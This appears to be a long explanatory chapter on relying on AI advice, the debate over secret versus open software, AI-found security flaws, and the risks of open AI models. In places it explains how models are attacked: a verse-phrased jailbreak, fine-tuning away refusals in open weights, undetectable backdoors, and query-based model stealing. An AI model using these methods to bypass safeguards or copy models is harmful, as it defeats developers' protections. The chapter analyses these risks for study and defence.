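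People can use AI well when they know the subject and see the AI's results repeatedly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with 16 different AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. Teams of people and AI did better than either alone. In 5.5% of cases, a team reached the right answer although neither the players nor the AI had it at first.

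The players made more mistakes by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, while incorrect suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. But when one of the AI teammates agreed with their own wrong answer, they failed to take the other teammate's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this.

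The other part of the game tested whether players could judge a black box AI, one whose reasoning they couldn't see. An AI teammate could answer a question by itself, at the risk of losing points, and the players could mute it for the rest of the game. Given the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute it. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether players muted it, and muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams. Players usually muted the AI too late, after they had already lost points to its wrong answers. Even so, its track record was enough for them to make fairly good decisions, which gained them 79% of what a player with perfect foresight could have gained.

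### What has helped

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem. One trivia question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI teammate reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, answering "carbon" with 93% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9 can see that the answer is number 7, nitrogen. The players kept their own answer, which was right. More generally, Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

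References to sources can serve the same purpose. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. But an explanation can look easy to check when it isn't. The trivia players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better signs that the AI was right.

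Two-sided arguments give people a reason to doubt an answer, but it may not be a good one. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong. A reader who can't do the mathematics can't tell that the AI had made none of them. The method may therefore work partly by making people more cautious, which is more useful when half the answers are wrong than when nearly all are right.

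Raees and Papangelis list other measures that improved appropriate reliance in at least one experiment, including a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by giving their own answer first. Explanations that show which inputs mattered, such as those LIME and SHAP produce, had no clear effect in the experiments they reviewed, and neither did explanations based on similar examples. People took more care when they stood to lose something from a wrong answer, and they relied on AI less critically when a task was difficult.

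In 20 of the 22 studies, researchers had people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, because they couldn't otherwise measure who switched. Most chatbots and decision programs show their answer straight away. If the apartment experiments are a guide, people in ordinary use may notice fewer errors than these studies suggest.

Showing people the AI's confidence has helped less than one might expect. When the trivia players and their AI teammates disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence worked barely better than chance. A confidence score can help only if the system is usually right when it is confident and often wrong when it isn't.

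Another AI model can check an explanation for missing steps, but it can also wrongly flag sound explanations. When Park and colleagues asked a model in general terms whether an explanation contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions. When they described the kinds of error to look for, it caught 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations in both cases. Asking specifically about omissions raised the share caught to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the sound explanations, and people who receive that many false alarms may stop reading them.

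Several of these measures don't require anyone to see inside the model. A lender could train a separate program to flag applications unlike those in the training data, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest for unusual apartments, as easily for a black box as for a points score. It could also have loan officers record their own decisions before they see the model's.

Practice is harder to provide. The trivia teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds in which they consulted AI teammates, but the teams soon found out whether each answer was right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and will usually never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

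## Does hiding how software works keep it secure?

The security argument for glass box AI is that people who test a system for weaknesses could gain a lot from seeing how it works, though its users may gain little. This idea comes from ordinary software. In a Scientific American essay, Bagchi writes that many people in computing long thought hidden software would be secure because hackers couldn't examine it. He considers this largely disproved, since hackers can reverse-engineer a program by watching closely how it behaves, building a copy and looking for flaws to exploit. He argues that when software is open to view, well-meaning testers can report the flaws, "thereby minimizing cyberattacks".

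Bagchi is right that secrecy is a weak defense, but openness only gives people the chance to find flaws. Some flaws have stayed in public code for decades, and in 2026 AI models began finding such flaws much faster than people could fix them.

### What Kerckhoffs's principle asserts

Security by obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design as its main protection. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case against it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. One of his six principles was that a cipher must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later reduced this to the maxim "The enemy knows the system being used."

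In a good cipher, only the key has to be secret. The key is a number that the sender and receiver share. Suppose an enemy captures an army's cipher machine that uses keys of 128 binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years. If the enemy steals a key, the army can pick a new one in seconds. If the army relied on a secret design and the enemy learned it, the army would have to replace every machine. It might not know that the design had leaked, since everyone who builds or repairs the machines knows it too.

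The principle only limits what security may depend on. An army may still hide its machines, and publishing a design doesn't by itself make it safe. A cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet has only 25 useful keys, so an enemy can try them all in minutes whether or not the design is public.

### Threat models and managed disclosure

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can help. If engineers build a system as well as they can and then keep its design secret, attackers must first figure out how it works. But relying on secrecy is dangerous because it may give engineers a false sense of security, and attackers can still find flaws that nobody has announced.

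Hall and colleagues argue that openness improves security mainly through the practices that have developed around it. One is publishing a threat model, which lists the attacks a system withstands and those it does not. The makers of a messaging app might promise that nobody can read messages on their way between two phones, but not that the messages are safe from a thief who picks up an unlocked phone. Users then know which risks they have to guard against on their own, and researchers know which assumptions to test.

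Public testing has worked well for new ciphers. NIST runs competitions in which every candidate must be fully described in public, and researchers around the world try to break the candidates. In one case, an attack on a method called SIDH also broke SIKE, a leading candidate for a new standard, because SIKE was built on SIDH. Researchers could see at once that SIKE depended on the broken assumption, and the attack came before NIST had made SIKE a standard.

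Another practice is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a program to find software flaws with AI, the usual delay is 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair is available if that comes first. The alternative, full disclosure, immediately gives the details to everyone, including attackers.

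Even people who favor openness keep a flaw secret until developers can repair it, whereas a company that relies on obscurity hides the whole design indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure also needs a developer who welcomes reports. Some companies now pay for reports through bug bounties, but Hall and colleagues note that others still threaten researchers with legal action or forbid testing in their terms of service.

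### How well do many eyes work?

Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, often quote Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The security expert Bruce Schneier has added two conditions, which Hall and colleagues repeat: people must actually study the code, and developers must fix it promptly. Three famous cases show how these conditions can go unmet, and how even a careful reader can miss a fault.

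The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. To check that a connection was still working, one computer could send another a short message along with its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes, and receive that byte plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

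This OpenSSL code was public for two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon separately found the flaw in 2014. A great many people depended on OpenSSL, but only a handful developed it, and almost everyone else assumed that somebody was checking their work. Hiding the code would not have helped much, though, because Codenomicon's engineers found the flaw while improving a tool that tests programs from the outside.

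An attacker using the name Jia Tan took advantage of the open way volunteers maintain XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. Jia Tan made useful contributions for more than two years, until the overworked maintainer shared control of the project. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. The attacker disguised the harmful code as test data and put the script that activated it in the packages for download but not in the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

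Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils within weeks. He had not set out to review the software, but he noticed that logins on his computer were taking about half a second too long. Once he was suspicious, he could take the program apart and publish what he found, and the backdoor never reached most servers. Openness helped him investigate, but he first noticed the problem through luck and unusual attention to a small delay.

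Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. People read source code, but computers run a translation of it that another program, a compiler, produces. Thompson explained how to sabotage a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
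2. Make a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it adds both changes to that version.
3. Translate the altered compiler once, install the result, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the password when it compiles the login program, and it inserts the code that does this into every later compiler it compiles. Reading the source code can't reveal this, because the fault is only in the compiled programs.

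The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later worked out a check. A tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source again, and compares the output with what the suspect compiler produces from that source. If the two outputs are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless someone sabotaged both compilers in the same way. Testers need access to the source code to do this, even though reading the code isn't enough by itself.

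### AI models that find flaws

In 2026, AI greatly reduced the work of reading code. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using a new Anthropic model to search open-source programs for flaws. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model each took a file, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report. Another copy discarded reports about trivial problems.

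One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means "no slice yet". Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, numbered from zero. The last slice is then number 65,535, so FFmpeg treats unassigned space as part of that slice and writes data where it shouldn't.

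Carlini and colleagues don't think an attacker could easily use this flaw to do more than crash the program. The case is still revealing because FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Researchers had fed it millions of random videos, a technique called fuzzing, but neither fuzzing nor human review caught the flaw for 16 years. Random videos almost never contain 65,536 slices in one frame, and a person reading the code has to connect a number in one place with a counter in another to notice the flaw.

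Before making the model more widely available, Anthropic shared it with about 50 organizations so that they could fix important software. In about a month, they found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before.

Repairs to volunteer-run projects have been much slower. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of November 2:

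| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Only about 12% of the reported flaws are known to have been fixed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of those may be mistaken, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

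The 94% confirmation rate also overstates the reliability of the model's reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* repeats a warning, made about similar figures from May, that the reviewed cases were probably not a random sample. The model also overrated severity, as only one of eight published flaws it had called critical kept that rating after independent scoring. In one case, an attacker would already have needed a privileged password from inside the system, a requirement that is hard to see in source code.

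Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that transfers data in a wide range of devices. In his February talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), he explains that most open-source projects have a single maintainer, often working in their spare time. People were sending curl reports of invented flaws that a chatbot had written up in confident detail, and checking them took so much effort that the project ended its bug bounty. But curl has also fixed more than 100 real problems that specialized AI tools found.

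Linus's law is about finding flaws, which AI has made much easier. The law doesn't ensure that there are enough people to check the reports and write repairs, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Maintainers can at least fix a flaw by rewriting the faulty line of code, which nobody can do with the parameters of a trained network.

Attackers can use the same abilities. Once a maintainer publishes a repair, anyone can study what it changed, work out the flaw and attack people who haven't installed the repair yet. In a test with 50 known flaws in part of Firefox, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for its predecessor. The test left out some of the browser's other defenses, so some of these attacks would have failed against a real user. Still, the result suggests people have less time than before to install repairs.

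Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzing, because developers will be able to remove flaws before releasing a program. They warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, had been a prominent supporter of open source, but it closed its code in April 2026. An OECD incident summary, *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats*, attributes the decision to the threat from AI systems, such as Claude Mythos, that can quickly find and exploit flaws.

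Cal.com's chief executive defended the decision on a conference panel with Avery Pennarun, who runs the network-security company Tailscale. Pennarun published the transcript in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* under his pen name, apenwarr (2026). The executive said that no single check can establish that a program is secure, because AI reviewers give different verdicts on the same code. The executive also said that Cal.com didn't have access to Mythos, so somebody else might be able to break its software with a tool that the company couldn't use to defend it.

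Pennarun was more optimistic. He said most software has never had a security review and even carefully maintained programs get one only once or twice a year, whereas AI can examine every change as programmers make it. If developers take security seriously, which he admitted was "a stretch", he expected software to become really hard to attack instead of yielding ever more obscure flaws. He recommended keeping small programs off the public internet if their owners can't afford the best AI reviewers.

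Closing the code also may not keep AI out. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reverse-engineer closed-source software, which supports Bagchi's argument against secrecy. This applies most directly to programs that customers install, because an attacker with a copy can study it for as long as they like. If a program runs only on the company's servers, outsiders can send it requests but can't examine the program itself, so secrecy hides more. In Cal.com's case, however, anyone who downloaded the code before April still has it, and much of the new version is probably the same.

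Cal.com may therefore have gained some time, especially for code it writes from now on. Whether its customers are safer depends on how hard it searches for flaws in that time. If it searches as hard as it would if the code were public, secrecy is an extra obstacle for attackers, which Kerckhoffs would have allowed. But if it searches less because the code is hidden, it is relying on obscurity, and it has also lost the outsiders who might have reported flaws.

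### Proofs about 123 libraries

The Cal.com executive wanted a reliable way to establish that a program is secure. A mathematical proof can do this for a precisely stated property. Formal verification, as this is called, used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company named Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. (A library is a collection of code that other programs use.)

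The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds random inputs to a particular entry point in a library and checks for crashes. They turned each test into a statement about every possible input below a certain size. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of exactly 100 bytes alone, so no test could try them all. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and a program called Rocq checked every step.

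EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes at those 239 points. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), trying to write the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, because Claude couldn't prove a false statement.

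The proofs are open to view, but they run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read or understand as a whole. People can rely on Rocq, a much smaller program, to check them, but somebody still has to understand the statement that each proof establishes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and describing the system correctly. Both work for a company that sells this kind of help, but their point is sound. Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

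The proofs cover the compiled code that the computer runs, so if a sabotaged compiler like Thompson's had added a memory error, Claude could not have completed the proof. But a login program that accepts a secret password doesn't crash. Unless someone also proved that only authorized users can get in, that program would pass, and so could a well-written backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

### Public numbers that nobody explained

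Publishing every detail of a design may not satisfy people if nobody explains the choices behind it. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help to secure much of the web. Each of the most widely used ones has the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number and b is a constant. An unlucky or malicious choice of b might make the curve easier to break. NIST therefore published a "seed" for each curve, an arbitrary number that goes through a scrambling function called a hash to determine b. Anyone could repeat the calculation. But the seeds came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, and the agency didn't say how it had chosen them.

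The hash prevents anyone from working backward from a weak curve to a suitable seed, but it doesn't stop them from trying seed after seed. If the NSA had secretly known of a weakness that affects one curve in a trillion, it could have expected to find one after about a trillion attempts, and the seed it published would have looked as random as any other. People had grounds for suspicion. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

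According to cryptographers' lore, the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were hashes of a joke about giving an NSA employee named Jerry a raise. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude to show that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the procedure. The seed for the most popular curve, P-256, appears when the generator starts from 1:52 a.m. GMT on August 16, 1997.

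The discovery sharply limits how much the NSA could have cheated. Valsorda supposes that the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 as the starting time, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. This gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. A proposed method of planting a weak curve needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. The NSA also skipped about half of the suitable seeds, and nobody knows why, but the allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this.

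Valsorda says specialists had no serious concerns about the curves even before this, partly because nobody had found a weakness in 25 years of trying. The missing explanation mostly harmed public confidence. The NSA could have avoided the problem by deriving the seeds from something it could not choose, such as the digits of pi, and saying so.

### A weakness that stays secret for now

A more serious announcement followed on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The faults are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Cryptographers had always been free to look for such faults because the standards are public, but none had reported these.

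The companies told the US government but did not publish their methods or say which algorithms are affected. They see no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Withholding the methods is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the companies aren't asking anyone to rely on the secret for long. They want people to replace the affected cryptography before attackers learn how to break it, as in coordinated disclosure. But while a maintainer can often repair a program in two weeks, many organizations will have to change their encryption, and some will take years. Replacing the cryptography also can't protect old messages if the weaknesses let attackers decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

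Secrecy makes defenders' work harder here. A bank can't tell which of its systems are most exposed, and independent cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are or whether the new standards avoid them. The secret may not last, either. The companies point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, and the others can now learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies also cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have not said when, or whether, they will publish the methods.

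## Does opening an AI model help its defenders or its attackers?

The security argument for open software depends on people being able to fix its flaws. A trained neural network is much harder to fix because it has no faulty line of code to rewrite, and people who have downloaded its parameters can ignore any new version. Opening a model still helps researchers find its faults, but attackers may be able to exploit those faults for much longer. Keeping a model closed protects it less than its owner might expect, because its answers and explanations reveal a lot about it.

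### Where the comparison with software fails

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, but explains it if the request is in verse. The developer can train it to refuse such poems, but this changes many parameters at once. The model may then refuse harmless poems too, or still answer if the request is a song. The developer has to test for these problems and may miss some. Giving a developer 90 days' private warning of a flaw also achieves less if the developer cannot reliably fix it in that time. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, mainly because flaws are hard to fix in both AI and biosecurity.

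One difference between opening an AI model and opening other software is the training data. The makers of a messaging app can publish its code without publishing anyone's messages. But a model's behavior depends on the data it learned from, so an examiner who wants to know why it is biased may need data that the developer has no right to share. Publishing only the parameters can still expose private data, because models memorize some of their training data and attackers can sometimes extract it.

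It is also less clear whom to warn about a flaw in an AI model than about one in ordinary software. If a model can be made to output a patient's medical record, the person who discovers this could tell the developer, the hospital that supplied the record or the patient, and their interests may conflict. Fixing the flaw by protecting the training data often makes the model less accurate, whereas making ordinary software more private usually makes it slower.

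The last difference is that a model may become less useful once people know what it measures. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in computer security, where a well-designed cipher works just as well after publication.

A company that releases a model's parameters can't take them back. Hall and colleagues describe how organizations once posted "anonymized" data online, including people's Netflix histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in it. Researchers showed that those people could be identified, but by then anyone might have had a copy.

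### Gaming a model that people can read

Imagine a fraud filter that adds up 100 facts about a payment, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and blocks the payment if the score is above a cutoff. A thief who can read the weights lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises all the others by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0

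A thief who had to guess the direction of each change would do much worse. Most of the changes would cancel out, so the score would typically move by about 0.1, up as often as down. Attackers who have a neural network's parameters can use its gradient to choose the direction of each change when they calculate adversarial examples.

The bank can also use the weights to calculate that changes of this size can't lower any score by more than 1.0. A payment that originally scores more than 1.0 above the cutoff will therefore still be blocked after the thief alters it. The bank can have a person review payments that score just below the cutoff. A useful limit like this is much harder to calculate for a large neural network. The bank therefore benefits from a model it can understand, but it loses some protection if it lets thieves see the model too.

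Ordinary people also respond to published rules. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) note in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that a revealed model may be easier to game and so predict less accurately. Hall and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the economics adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

When people know which inputs a model uses, they can change their behavior to get a better score. Whether this does any harm depends on what the inputs measure. Suppose a lender announces that low debt and having several credit cards raise an applicant's score. An applicant who pays off a loan to raise their score is also more likely to repay the next one, because they have fewer bills to cover, so the lender should welcome the change. Opening two more cards also raises the score, but it doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay. In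 the lender's old records, people with several cards may have been good customers because other banks had already checked them. Once applicants open cards just to raise their scores, the number of cards becomes a much weaker predictor of repayment.

Publishing a rule is therefore mostly harmless if its inputs are real causes of the outcome, or if people can't change them. Rudin's short rule list for predicting arrests is fairly safe in this respect, because defendants can't change their age or sex, and they keep their number of prior offenses down by not committing crimes. A lender that wants to publish its score may have to drop inputs like the number of credit cards and accept a somewhat less accurate model.

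Opening the model is riskier for fraud and spam filters because they detect symptoms that an attacker can change. A spammer who learns that a filter flags certain words will replace them and send otherwise the same spam.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

A thief who can send the fraud filter invented payments and see the exact scores can work out its weights, even if the bank keeps them secret. The filter is a linear model, like the loan score, so it has a constant, b, and one weight for each of its d inputs (w₁, w₂ and so on). The thief first sets every input to zero, which gives a score of b. Setting only the first input to 1 then gives b + w₁, and subtracting b leaves w₁. Repeating this for the other inputs brings the total to d + 1 queries, or 101 for the fraud filter. If zeros and ones aren't allowed, other values work as long as each query adds new information.

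In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this idea on commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them using only queries. Copying one logistic regression on Amazon took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes. A decision tree on BigML, which required a different method, took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At BigML's prices, 4,013 queries cost between about 40 cents and $20.

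Developers can make a model harder to copy by having it return a yes or no instead of a score. Tramèr and colleagues then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but they could still make copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

Explanations make a model easier to copy. Some services explain an output by giving the model's gradient, which for a linear model is the list of weights. One query that returns both the score and the gradient therefore reveals the whole linear model, because an attacker can subtract the weighted sum of the inputs from the score to find the constant term, b.

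Milli and colleagues extended this to neural networks with one layer of hidden units. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the gradient stays the same until one of them switches. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a line through the space of possible inputs and asks for the gradient at two points on it.
2. If the gradients differ, at least one unit has switched between the points. The attacker keeps halving the distance until the points are on either side of a single switch.
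3. The difference between the two gradients is that unit's contribution to the model, except that its sign may be wrong.
4. The attacker repeats this for every unit, then uses a few ordinary outputs to work out the signs.

The number of queries grows a little faster than the number of units and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) give a practical example from the same work. A copy of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 with labels alone.

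Advice to rejected applicants has the same problem. If a lender tells an applicant that $3,000 more income would have led to approval, it reveals a point on the boundary between approval and rejection. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used 1,000 such answers to build a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time, and another attack that recovered decision trees exactly. Giving applicants several ways to succeed helps them more, but it also makes the copy better. The lender can limit how many questions each person asks, but it can't give useful advice without revealing something about its model.

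Nor can it prevent copying just by withholding explanations. LIME needs only black-box access, so attackers can produce explanations of their own.

### Explanations that reveal people's data

Suppose a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV. Anyone who can show that a particular person was in the training data has learned that person's diagnosis. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that explanations based on gradients can reveal whether someone was in the training data. A model's predictions tend to be more certain for cases it was trained on, which usually lie further from the boundary between one answer and another. The numbers in an explanation depend partly on this distance, so they can reveal which cases were used in training.

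The leak ranges from serious to negligible. In one test on home-loan data that Oksuz and colleagues discuss, attackers tried to tell whether applicants were in the training data by looking at how much each would have to change to get a different decision. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the people who were not in the data, the attack correctly flagged 5.13% of those who were. About 84% of the people flagged would have been in the data if the two groups were the same size, but only 34% if outsiders were ten times as numerous. On two other data sets, several versions of the attack were hardly better than guessing.

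An explanation can also reveal the facts that it explains. For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP's credit for an input is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

credit = w × (value − average)

Suppose each missed payment lowers a score by 20 points, the average applicant has missed one, and an applicant's explanation shows that missed payments lowered their score by 40 points relative to the average. The applicant must have missed 40 / 20 = 2 more payments than average, or three in total. Someone who posts their explanation online to complain about the lender therefore also publishes part of their application. Attacks on more complex models give less exact results, but Oksuz and colleagues cite successful ones on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

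Developers can explain a black box by training a simple glass-box model to imitate it and then releasing that model. One study in the review found that some of these glass boxes revealed more about who was in the training data than the black box did.

Developers can reduce the leaks by changing the explanations. In another of the studies, such changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defense always works, so a developer has to test the explanations it plans to release.

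### The dispute over distillation

A leading language model has too many parameters for an outsider to recover by solving equations, although *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the probabilities the model assigns to words can reveal details such as its size. But a competitor may not need the parameters. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" now means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model then imitates the stronger model's behavior, much as Wiener's white boxes imitated a black box.

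In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the same companies and three others, including Alibaba, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

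China rejects the charges. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry urging the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral method that US companies also use. Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate and says leading laboratories routinely distill their own models. It objects that the accused companies used fake accounts and broke its terms of service.

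It is hard to tell how much the copying helped. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from the best models is useful but far from the main reason for Chinese laboratories' progress, which would continue without it. The number of exchanges measures only how much data a company collected, so it can't show how much its models improved. The advisory's timeline is also puzzling, because it says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on sale until later in 2025.

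The agencies recommend that US companies watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. This could spoil a competitor's training data, but could also mislead honest researchers. An outside auditor who sends a model thousands of automated questions may look like someone copying it, and wouldn't know that the answers were altered.

### Should companies release a model's weights?

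A company that releases an open-weight model gives up these secrets on purpose. The most obvious beneficiaries are outside researchers. Access to the parameters let Sheshadri and colleagues plant hidden behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B and let Cyberey and colleagues find a bias that the usual test had missed. Neither group could have done this work on a closed model without the owner's help.

Open weights also make users less dependent on the developer. A hospital that has tested an open-weight model on its own patients can keep using that version on its own computers. The developer can't change it, withdraw it or see the patients' records. Businesses value this freedom too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, published by the technology investor Sequoia Capital, describes Western firms building products on Chinese open models. One US laboratory, Thinking Machines, trained its own model partly on text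 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It could do this lawfully, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* suggests that open models may also be easier to learn from because developers can modify them.

But users still have to trust whoever trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant some backdoors that no feasible test can detect, even one with full access to the model. Downloading the parameters therefore protects a hospital from later interference but can't guarantee that the model had no backdoor to begin with.

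Opponents of open weights worry most that users can remove the safeguards. A chatbot refuses dangerous requests largely because its developer trained it to, and anyone with the parameters can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The developer of a closed model can also filter requests and ban users. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse it disrupted over nine months, including fraud, hacking and work on biological threats. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen them. Anthropic warns that distilled copies of its models are also unlikely to keep the safeguards.

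Closed models also get misused. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defenses, aimed at Taiwan. Because the model was closed, Anthropic had a chance to catch them, but only after they had used it.

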